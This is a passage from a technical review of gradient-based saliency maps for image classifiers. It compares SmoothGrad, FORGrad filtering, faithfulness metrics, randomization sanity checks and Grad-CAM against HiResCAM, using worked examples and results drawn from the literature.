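The middle row covers a step of 0.063, from a trough of the ripple to the next crest. The ripple supplies 0.2 of the total change of 0.263, about 76%, so a map that leaves it out misses most of the change. Over the unit range, the ripple contributes only −0.026, and the raw gradient is wrong by a factor of six. For steps that start at zero, the raw gradient is the better guide up to a length of about 0.038, and SmoothGrad is better for longer steps. In Strevens's terms, the ripple is a difference-maker for the small change but irrelevant to the large one.

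The noise level can also reverse the ranking of two pixels. If the model has a second input $y$ with a constant slope of 3, the raw gradient ranks $x$ first, by 6 to 3, while SmoothGrad at $s = 0.1$ ranks $y$ first, by 3 to 1. The order switches at a noise level of about 0.027. Two people using different noise levels could therefore disagree about which pixel mattered more, even if each had a correct map of a blurred model.

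These figures assume infinitely many copies. With the recommended 50, the ripple doesn't cancel completely and leaves a random error of about 0.5 in a slope whose true value is 1. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 5,000 copies. Some of the speckle in a real SmoothGrad map may therefore come from the sampling rather than the network.

### Absolute values before averaging

When people ignore the signs of the gradient, the result depends on whether they drop them before or after averaging. If they average first, the map still shows the size of the blurred model's slope. If they drop the signs first, the positive and negative slopes of the ripple can no longer cancel, and the average in the example is about 3.2 instead of 1. This average measures how strongly the model responds near the photograph, whether or not those responses add up to a lasting change in the score, so it is no longer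 the gradient of the blurred model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue more generally that attributions are meaningful only relative to their mathematical assumptions, which studies should report.

Squaring the gradients before averaging has a similar effect. In the example, the average square is 13.5, with 1 from the line and 12.5 from the ripple, and adding more noise doesn't change this. Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend squaring in their work on spectral properties. Their formula implies that the squared version also suppresses fast components as the noise grows, but the ripple is a counterexample.

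Still, in their ImageNet experiment, squaring the gradients before averaging them improved SmoothGrad's deletion score from 0.179 to 0.157 (lower is better). The map that kept the fluctuations was somewhat better at finding pixels whose removal lowers the network's confidence. We can't attribute all of the gain to the fluctuations, because the unsquared version ranked pixels by both sign and size, and squaring also removed the sign.

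### Measuring the distance from the raw gradient

Mehrpanah and colleagues, in their study of complexity and faithfulness, connect the two kinds of frequency. They call the average spatial frequency of a map its *expected frequency*:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

Here $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's variation at spatial frequency $\omega$, after replacing each value with its rank. By their informal theorem, when neighbouring input values are strongly correlated, as in images, the more sharply the network's function changes, the more high spatial frequencies its gradient contains. This would explain why SmoothGrad, which filters the function, also tends to reduce visual noise in the map.

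The proof replaces the network with a kernel method, which scores an image by its similarity to the training images. It measures similarity with the Laplace kernel, $e^{-\lvert x - x'\rvert}$, which has a sharp peak where two images agree. Suppose the photograph is darker than a training image at one end of a row of pixels and brighter at the other. The derivative is positive where the photograph is darker, because raising a pixel value there brings the two images closer, and negative where it is brighter. At the crossing the derivative jumps from one sign to the other, so neighbouring pixels get very different values, whereas with a rounded peak the change would be gradual.

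Mehrpanah and colleagues advise caution because much of the theory is idealized. The kernel description strictly applies to infinitely wide networks, and the proof considers a single training image and treats pixels as a continuous line. In one of their own results, contrary to the theory, a vision transformer with smooth activation units had a higher expected frequency (0.248) than one with ReLUs (0.239).

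In ordinary convolutional networks the results fit better. These are the figures for the ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Network | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 |
| Smooth activations | 0.202 | 0.196 |

SmoothGrad removes a lot from the ReLU network's map and hardly anything from the smooth network's. But it doesn't bring the ReLU network's map down to the smooth network's level, at least with the amount of noise used.

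Developers could train smoother networks, whose raw gradients are readable as they stand, and Bhusal and colleagues argue for something similar when they blur activation maps during training. But a smoother network's map can't explain the decisions of the network it replaces, which may also be the better classifier. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training both networks at 60% accuracy to make the comparison fair. When they let training continue, the smoothest networks ended up less accurate. They attribute this to the restriction on fine detail, which would mean that some of what smoothing removes is useful. But ReLU networks also have better-established starting weights, which could explain part of the difference.

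The weakness of this approach is in the definition of faithfulness. With $\tilde{f}$ as the surrogate, the explanation gap introduced earlier is

$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde{f}) = \int \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde{f}(x) \rVert^2 \, dx$$

The raw gradient has no surrogate, so $\tilde{f} = f$ and its gap is zero. As Mehrpanah and colleagues note, this follows immediately from the definition. No experiment could therefore use the gap to show that the raw gradient is unfaithful. In the ripple example, the raw gradient has a gap of zero even though it overstates the change across the unit range sixfold. The gap is a useful measure of how far a method has moved from the raw gradient, but it doesn't show whether the move was a mistake.

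The proxy they measure in practice also barely distinguishes Integrated Gradients from the raw gradient, though the two explain different things. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph, to explain how the network's output changes between the two. It shifts the expected frequency of the ReLU network's map by only 0.007.

### Stability across networks

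Ideally, two networks that learn the same task from different photographs would produce maps that agree. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) study how smoothing affects this agreement. They define *stability error* as the expected change in a map when one training example is swapped for another, and *fidelity error* as the distance between the smoothed map and the unsmoothed one. They prove an upper limit on each error. The limit on stability error falls as the noise level rises, while the limit on fidelity error grows in proportion to the noise level.

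Upper limits alone can't establish a trade-off, because the true errors may be much smaller. A linear model, for example, has no fidelity error at any noise level. Most of the evidence for a trade-off therefore comes from experiments. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50s on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps for the same test images, with and without 15% noise. They also compared networks with different training recipes and architectures, including Swin-T, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network. They measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps, and overlap, which is the number of pixels in both maps' top 500 divided by the number in either map's top 500.

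| What differs | Similarity, raw | Similarity, smoothed | Overlap, raw | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training recipe | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap in most of these comparisons, but the agreement is still low. An overlap of 0.122 means that the two ResNet-50s shared roughly 109 of their 500 highest-ranked pixels, up from about 57 without smoothing. Fidelity error rose steadily with the noise level on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as the theory suggests.

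Smoothing may increase agreement by removing details that differ between networks by accident of training and have little effect on their decisions. Or each network may have learned to rely on its own fine-grained cues, in which case smoothing makes the maps agree by hiding a real difference. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it compares only the maps and never changes the photograph to see how the networks respond.

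Ye and Farnia suggest that someone debugging a misclassification needs fidelity rather than stability, since the quirks of that one network may be the cause. A scientist who uses a classifier to learn about the world, for example to find which part of a retinal photograph is related to anaemia, needs a pattern that would reappear in another network. The scientist therefore has less reason to care about a cue that only one network uses. This illustrates Sullivan's point that what an explanation may leave out depends on its purpose.

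### When smoothing lowers infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, reached what looks like the opposite result, that a moderate amount of smoothing can make an explanation more faithful. They test a map by its predictions. Suppose we subtract a change $I$ from the image. If the map $\Phi$ is a good guide, multiplying each part of the change by the map's value there and adding up the results should give the drop in the score. *Infidelity* is the average squared error of this prediction:

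$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^{T}\Phi - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

The researcher has to choose the distribution of $I$, which might consist of small nudges, blanked-out squares or the removal of the whole picture.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the benefit of smoothing with a function of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, whose gradient alternates between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ in narrow bands. At the point $(20, 11.9)$ the function equals 16, and raising $b$ by 4 raises it to 18, though the gradient there, $(1, 0)$, suggests that $b$ is irrelevant. Averaging the gradient over a large neighbourhood gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which correctly predicts the increase of 2. The two-pixel network in the previous section also had a gradient of $(1, 0)$, but its second pixel had no effect, so the blurred map of $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ was wrong, whereas SmoothGrad would have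 left the map unchanged.

They also prove a condition under which smoothing helps. The infidelity of the smoothed map is at most the average infidelity of the original maps nearby, multiplied by

$$\frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

$C_1$ is small when the model's response to the change varies much less from place to place than the map's errors do. $C_2$ is small when the map's errors have opposite signs at neighbouring points, so they cancel in the average. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if the whole factor is positive and well below 1, and nothing ensures that a given network meets this condition.

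In their experiments, SmoothGrad lowered the raw gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they multiplied the maps by the image and blanked out squares instead, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.25 to 0.24 on ImageNet. The ImageNet gain is tiny, and each figure is an average over only 50 images. As they increased the smoothing on MNIST, infidelity fell and then rose, while the maps became steadily less sensitive to small changes in the image. Low sensitivity alone doesn't make a map a good explanation, because a map that never changed would be perfectly insensitive but explain nothing.

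These results don't contradict those of Mehrpanah or Ye and Farnia, because the metrics measure faithfulness to different things. The explanation gap and fidelity error both compare a map with the raw gradient, so they are zero without smoothing, and smoothing can only increase them. Infidelity compares a map with how the model's output changes when the image changes. Yeh and colleagues prove that the raw gradient is the best map when the changes are vanishingly small. For larger changes, combining their formula for the best map with that of Agarwal and colleagues shows that if the change $I$ is random noise with standard deviation $s$, the map with the lowest infidelity is exactly SmoothGrad at noise level $s$.

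The line with a ripple shows the reversal. These are the infidelities at $x = 0$ for the raw slope of 6 and the smoothed slope of 1:

| Typical size of the change | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad, $s = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.255 | 0.005 |

For the small changes, the raw gradient's infidelity is about 36 times lower than SmoothGrad's, and for the large ones SmoothGrad's is about 51 times lower. Even for the large changes, SmoothGrad leaves out the ripple, which accounts for a third of the variation in the output across the noisy copies and which no straight line can capture.

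Yeh and colleagues also ran a small test in which they knew roughly what the model used. They put a picture of a bird or a frog in one half of an image and a caption in the other, then trained one network that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people used maps to judge which half a network was using. They were right 47% of the time with raw gradients and 50% with SmoothGrad, which is no better than guessing, even though SmoothGrad lowered the infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38. They were right 88% of the time with a map computed to minimise infidelity for the removal of one half or the other, which was the change the question was about.

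## Filtering out fine grain from pooling layers

Averaging over noisy copies can't remove a pattern that is the same in every copy, and some layers of an image classifier add such a pattern to the gradient. In ResNet-50, these layers shrink the grid of responses as a photograph passes through, and when the gradient is passed backward, they spread it unevenly over the larger grid. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, argue that much of the speckle comes from these layers and that filtering it out makes maps more faithful. This is the strongest case for calling speckle an artifact, because the cause is unrelated to what the network has learned about cats.

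### How shrinking a grid produces a checkerboard

Max-pooling divides the responses into small blocks and passes on only the largest value in each. With blocks of 2 by 2, a 4 by 4 grid shrinks like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1&2&0\\0&2&1&5\\4&1&0&1\\2&3&6&2\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}3&5\\4&6\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the score is the sum of the four surviving values, 18. Raising the 3 slightly raises the score by the same amount, but raising the 1 beside it does nothing. The gradient is therefore 1 at the largest value in each block and 0 everywhere else. Average-pooling, which passes on the mean of each block, would spread the gradient evenly:

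$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{max-pooling}}\quad\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{average-pooling}}\quad\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{strided convolution}}$$

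The grid on the right comes from a strided convolution, a layer that shrinks the responses by moving a small filter across them in steps of two. In this example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), the filter adds three of the values in each block and subtracts the fourth. Each position is multiplied by only one of the filter's four weights, so the weights reappear in the gradient as a regular pattern. Single-cell filters are the extreme case. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that some of ResNet-50's single-cell filters move in steps of two, so they use only a quarter of the positions and send no gradient to the rest.

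The max-pooling pattern depends on the photograph. Noise can change which response in a block is largest, so SmoothGrad partly evens out this pattern. It can't even out the grid from a strided layer, because that grid is the same in every noisy copy.

### Evidence that the design of the network causes the speckle

Muzellec and colleagues first compared two families of methods. White-box methods, such as the raw gradient, use the network's internal workings. Black-box methods only run the network on altered images. RISE, for example, hides random parts of the photograph and records how the score changes. The team broke each map into its spatial frequencies, averaged the result over 1,000 images and measured how steeply the amplitude fell as the frequency rose. The white-box maps contained more high frequencies. White-box methods also tended to score lower on faithfulness, but they were much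 faster. Computing raw gradients for 100 images took 0.78 seconds, while RISE took 626 seconds.

Muzellec and colleagues then followed the gradient back through ResNet-50 layer by layer. Its share of high frequencies jumped wherever the network had shrunk the grid and stayed fairly level in between. An untrained ResNet-50 showed much the same jumps. The jumps became much smaller when they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, but they also replaced the strided convolutions, so this experiment doesn't separate the two causes. But VGG16, which shrinks its grids by max-pooling alone, behaved the same way. They add in their slides that the effect accumulates with depth and that training doesn't reduce it.

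None of this shows that the high frequencies are useless, so they also tested how well a filtered gradient predicts the network's output. For a small change $\varepsilon$ to the image,

$$f(x + \varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

Muzellec and colleagues removed more and more of the high frequencies from the gradient and measured the error of the prediction made from it. The error stayed close to that of the unfiltered gradient. Gradients made of zeros, random noise or shuffled values had larger errors. On two newer networks, the zeros and the shuffled values had roughly ten times the error of the most heavily filtered gradient. They conclude that the high frequencies are "non-informative and can be considered as noise".

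### A correct derivative

The gradient through a max-pooling layer is nevertheless the correct derivative of the function the network computes. The 4 by 4 grid shows what we gain and lose by replacing it with something smoother. Here the smoothed gradient is the average of the raw gradient over each block, ¼ everywhere:

| Change to the responses | Actual change in score | Raw gradient predicts | Smoothed gradient predicts |
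|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen raised by 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The 3 raised by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| The 2 in the same block raised by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| That 2 raised by 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Largest values raised by 0.075, the others lowered by 0.025 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

When a change treats all the positions in a block alike, the two gradients make the same prediction, so a test that mostly uses such changes can't show whether the fine detail matters. The bottom row shows a small step along the part of the gradient that filtering removes. This step always changes the score, but the filtered gradient predicts no change. The prediction test therefore shows that the high frequencies add little for the changes Muzellec and colleagues tried, not that they carry no information. A camera would hardly ever produce the change in the bottom row, but someone trying to fool the network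 might.

The row with the larger change gives "artifact" a reasonable meaning. The raw gradient marks the 2 as irrelevant because it is smaller than the 3, though only slightly. That is misleading for changes of a realistic size, and smoothing helps, as it did with the ripple. The argument fails for strided filters that cover a single cell. The positions they skip have no influence through that layer, however large the change, so a blur gives them weight they shouldn't have.

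The result for the untrained network is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Muzellec and colleagues compared the amount of fine detail in the two networks' gradients, not its arrangement. The pooling layers may determine how much fine detail the gradient has, while the learned weights determine which pixels get which values.

Herdt and colleagues tested whether trained networks depend on the exact grid. They wanted clearer maps of the hidden layers of networks that detect tumours in tissue samples. One of their methods removes the checkerboard pattern by averaging the gradient at each strided layer over four slightly shifted versions. To see how this affects the model, they applied the same averaging in the forward pass. ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.29% to 53.25%, and ResNet-50's from 76.15% to 73.00%. So the network that corresponds to the smoothed gradient can classify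 much less accurately than the one we wanted to explain. They acknowledge that when they change only the backward pass, they no longer know whether they are explaining the original model.

They also replaced the strided layers with trained layers that shrink the grid more gently. With these, ResNet-34 kept an accuracy of 73.12% and its gradient had a much weaker checkerboard pattern. A network can evidently do without the checkerboard, but the original ResNet-34 had learned to work with it.

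### Choosing the cut-off by the score

FORGrad, the method Muzellec and colleagues propose, removes all spatial frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before computing the map. To choose the cut-off, they tried values from 224 (no filtering) down to 0 on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and kept the one with the highest average faithfulness score. They then reported the scores on 1,280 other photographs. Using separate photographs guards against a cut-off that suits only the images used to choose it, but the cut-off could still suit only the scoring method.

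The best cut-off also varied between explanation methods on the same network. If the filter removed only what the pooling layers add, we would expect the cut-off to depend mainly on the network. In one example the best value was 10, which removes nearly all fine detail, including any that reflects the network's response to fur.

The faithfulness score combines two tests. The deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures the area under the curve of the model's probability for the label, so lower is better. The insertion test starts from an image with none of the original pixels, restores the highest-ranked ones first, and measures the same area, so higher is better. Suppose the probability of "tabby cat" falls steadily from 0.9 to 0 as the first fifth of the pixels is removed. The deletion score is then 0.09. If the probability climbs steadily back to 0.9 as the first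 fifth is restored, and stays there, the insertion score is 0.81. Muzellec and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, which would give 0.72 here, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still uses the same difference.

These are the results for ResNet-50. The last two columns come from a check in which random noise, rather than the value zero, stood in for the missing pixels:

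| Method | Faithfulness, unfiltered → filtered | Deletion with noise | Insertion with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.27 → 0.37 |
| Gradient times image | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.23 → 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.31 → 0.34 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.33 → 0.39 |
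| SquareGrad | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.12 → 0.13 | 0.29 → 0.33 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.12 → 0.13 | 0.28 → 0.33 |

Guided Backprop discards negative gradients at every ReLU. SquareGrad and VarGrad are versions of SmoothGrad. SquareGrad averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

Filtering brought SmoothGrad close to RISE's score of 0.41 in less than a tenth of the time. But the gain depends on what fills the gaps. SmoothGrad improved by 0.14 with zeros and by only 0.03 with noise. Filtering also raised SmoothGrad's score from 0.11 to 0.17 in a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling, so removing a pooling artifact can't fully explain why filtering helps.

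The check with noise also shows that the improvement comes from insertion, which got better for six of the seven methods, while deletion got slightly worse for five. The filtered maps were better at choosing pixels that bring the label back, but no better at finding pixels whose removal lowers the network's confidence in it. A statistical test over all three networks found strong evidence of an effect for insertion (a Bayes factor of 11.3) but weak evidence for deletion (1.8).

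### Images unlike any in training

When a photograph has holes, or shows only scattered dots on an empty background, the network's output may change because the image looks strange rather than because evidence is missing. The photograph with the fur erased has the same problem.

In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues, including Fel, who also worked on FORGrad, found that the deletion ranking of more than 15 methods on ResNet-50 changed considerably with the choice of fill-in. They prove that the best method depends on the fill-in even for a linear model. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by the pixel's weight times its value, so the gradient times the image ranks the pixels best. Adding noise changes the score by the weight times the noise, whatever the pixel's value, so the raw gradient ranks them best.

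Insertion rankings were much more stable, but for a bad reason. About 80% of the insertion score builds up while the images are still very unlike real ones, as judged by the network's internal responses. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion therefore favours whichever method brings those responses close to the ones for real images in the fewest steps. A map that restores one solid piece of the cat probably does this sooner than a map that restores scattered dots. If so, a blur could raise the insertion score, where FORGrad made its gains, without making the map more faithful to the network.

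Muzellec and colleagues checked for a bias towards smooth maps by scoring random blobs and the same pixels scattered at random. Insertion scores hardly differed, at 0.187 for the blobs and 0.179 for the scattered pixels, and the combined score was slightly higher for the scattered pixels. This is evidence against a general preference for smoothness. But a random blob usually misses the object, so the metrics might still favor blurring a map that already roughly marks the cat. A third metric hardly changed after filtering, but they discounted it because it scored the scattered pixels much higher than the blobs in the same check.

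*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how some researchers start insertion from a blurred copy of the photograph instead of an empty image. The outline of the cat is then visible from the start, so the test restores mostly fine detail. A smooth map can score well on such a test because it restores the fur in the right place, but the score doesn't show that the network needed the fur. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion score shows that the restored pixels are sufficient along one sequence of altered images. Neither insertion nor deletion applies Sullivan's elimination rule to the part that the filter removed.

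### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) dealt with the unfamiliar images by training new networks on them. For each explanation method, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and measured its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy meant that the replaced pixels had been more informative.

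Their control experiment shows how badly images unlike the training data can distort a test. When they replaced 90% of the pixels at random, the original network's accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop occurred because the original network had not been trained on them.

Under this test, the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop were no better than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad was worse than a single gradient. SquareGrad and VarGrad did far better than any of these. VarGrad measures the fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages away, so its success suggests that they are not just noise. They seem to be largest where the image contains useful information. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the test is limited because the retrained network is not the one that the map explains, and it may learn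 to use cues that the original ignored.

Retraining doesn't remove the advantage of smooth maps either. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished maps without using the network, so the blur couldn't add information about it. In the 2026 version of their study, the blurred maps still scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on a later variant of the test meant to reduce such distortions.

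The shape of the missing region explains much of this. Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random from a set of bird photographs. A retrained network was right 71% of the time when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28% of the time when they formed a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble one another, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. Across explanation methods, smoother maps were associated with lower accuracy after retraining, so some of VarGrad's advantage may also come from the shape of its maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that its own detailed maps matched Grad-CAM on this test once they were smoothed.

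### Scrambling the weights

Researchers can also test a map by changing the network instead of the photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned weights of an image classifier with random ones, starting at the output and working back through 17 blocks of layers. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as those weights are replaced. Raw gradients and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided Backprop maps, which are clean and show the object's edges crisply, barely changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use a neural network.

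Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Raw gradients and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, but the Guided Backprop map of a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Yet in the FORGrad experiments, Guided Backprop had a much higher faithfulness score than the raw gradient. Filtering didn't change which methods passed the randomization test.

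Later work has made the test look less decisive. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that maps of pure noise pass with some of the best scores, because two unrelated noise patterns have almost nothing in common. The raw gradient may therefore pass partly because it is speckled. The paper also shows that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, random weights above them can't make the network respond to it. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry so much of the signal past a randomized layer that the output scores remain correlated with the original ones.

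The result of the sanity check also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), networks learned to label one of two objects in a picture and ignore the other, and both the raw gradient and Guided Backprop passed the check. Sarpong and Commey call passing necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the check only to complement other tests.

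*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, shows that a failed randomization test can be hard to interpret. After its authors scrambled the final classifier, SmoothGrad maps of 40 apple images still had a correlation of 0.75 with the original maps, against 0.39 for Grad-CAM. They conclude that simple image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map. But most of the network was still intact, so by Binder and colleagues' argument, some of the similarity may faithfully reflect what the network computes. The correlation fell to about 0.3 when they scrambled more layers.

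*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the computations behind the maps instead of the maps. It treats an explanation as a set of weighted paths from the output back to the input and measures how far the paths shift when the model's weights are randomized. Randomizing just the top layer shifted them almost as far as possible. Yet on a vision transformer, one method's maps kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals even after every layer was randomized. Across images, the similarity of two maps was almost unrelated to the similarity of the paths that produced them.

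## Averaging gradients across the image

Grad-CAM passed the randomization test that Guided Backprop failed, and its maps have almost no speckle. It also averages gradients, but over the positions in a single image instead of over noisy copies of that image.

### From activations to a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method. To explain the label "tabby cat" for ResNet-50, it goes through six steps:

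1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the 2,048 activation maps $A^k$ from the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the cat score with respect to every value in these maps.
3. Average the gradients over the 49 positions of each map, which leaves one weight per map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Set negative values to zero.
6. Enlarge the 7 by 7 grid to 224 by 224 and fill in the new values by interpolation.

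Before the enlargement, the map is

$$L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its units respond to meaningful features, such as parts of objects, and still preserve roughly where those features are. They cut the negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the photograph.

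*CAMERAS*, by Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, identifies two places where this procedure loses detail. The third step replaces 49 gradients with a single number. The last step turns 49 numbers into 50,176, so interpolation supplies 99.9% of the values in the finished map. Cutting the negative values also discards the evidence against the label, but that is a deliberate choice about what to show.

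### A corner that lowered the score

A network with a single 2 by 2 activation map shows what the averaging can do. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the four activations, so the gradients are simply the weights:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{activations}}\quad\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{gradients}}\quad\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Grad-CAM}}\quad\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-4&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{true contributions}}$$

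The mean gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives the top left corner 2 and the bottom right corner 1. But the top left corner contributed −4 to the score and the bottom right contributed 6, so the map gives its highest value to the corner that lowered the score. Setting that corner's activation to zero would raise the score from 2 to 6.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, describe the averaging as a projection onto a uniform pattern. Here it splits the gradients into 0.5 at every position and a removed part:

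$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1.5&-0.5\\-0.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The squares of the original gradients add up to 10, and those of the uniform part add up to 1. Averaging keeps a tenth of the gradient by this measure and removes the rest, including the difference in sign between the two corners.

### Multiplying before averaging

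Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed a simple change. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, position by position, and only then adds up the maps:

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

In the example this gives −4 and 6, the true contributions.

The HiResCAM paper proves that the method's maps always match the model's computation at the last convolutional layer if only one fully connected layer follows it. That fully connected layer has a weight for each activation and label, and a label's score is the sum of the weighted activations plus a constant. The gradient of the score with respect to an activation is therefore that activation's weight, so each cell of the HiResCAM map is exactly what the activations at that position added to the score. The proof doesn't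 cover networks with several fully connected layers at the end, such as VGG16, or maps taken from earlier layers.

For ResNet-50, the two methods give the same map. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end in global average pooling, so they average each activation map themselves before applying the final weights. Every position in a map then has the same gradient, and averaging 49 equal numbers changes nothing. The mistake in the 2 by 2 example therefore can't happen in these networks, and the detail missing from Grad-CAM's map of the tabby photograph is due to the coarse grid, not to averaging gradients.

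Even an exact map of this kind is exact only at the level of cells. A unit in the last layer responds to a much wider area than the 32 by 32 pixels under its cell, and the map doesn't show what in that area the unit responded to, which could be the fur or the outline.

Draelos and Carin compared the methods on variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, where the methods differ. They used photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection with outlined objects, and measured how far each map was from the true contributions. For the ResNet-34 variant, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, and was 2.34 for cats. HiResCAM's distance was zero, which follows from the proof and isn't a separate experimental finding.

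### Lung findings that appeared on the heart

In *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021), Draelos and Carin trained a network called AxialNet on 36,316 chest scans to detect 80 abnormalities. AxialNet scores each slice of a scan and averages the scores. It has a separate weight for every feature at every position within a slice, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can give different explanations, and the proof extends to AxialNet.

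In examples of three lung findings, Grad-CAM marked the heart or the body wall, although the exact map showed that the network had used the lungs. Draelos and Carin suspect that some features respond to light grey tissue. These features would be most active in the heart, which is a lighter grey than the lung next to it. Because Grad-CAM gives a feature the same weight everywhere, it would then highlight the heart, as it did the top left corner in the example. For three other findings, the two maps looked much alike.

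They also measured what percentage of the highlighted area lay in organs where the abnormality can occur. Then they retrained the network with a penalty for raising a score on the basis of other organs:

| Training | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| With the penalty | 21.4 | 27.6 |

The retrained network's gain was 6.9 points when measured with HiResCAM but only 1.3 points with Grad-CAM. We would expect a larger gain with HiResCAM because the penalty was computed from its maps. But HiResCAM is exact for this network, so the 6.9-point gain reflects a real change in what the network used.

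A low percentage doesn't mean an exact map is wrong. For one patient, the ordinary network's HiResCAM map for hardened arteries highlighted fat in the body wall. Body fat is a risk factor for the condition but can't be used to diagnose it, so the map showed a fault in the network.

### Tumours smaller than a grid cell

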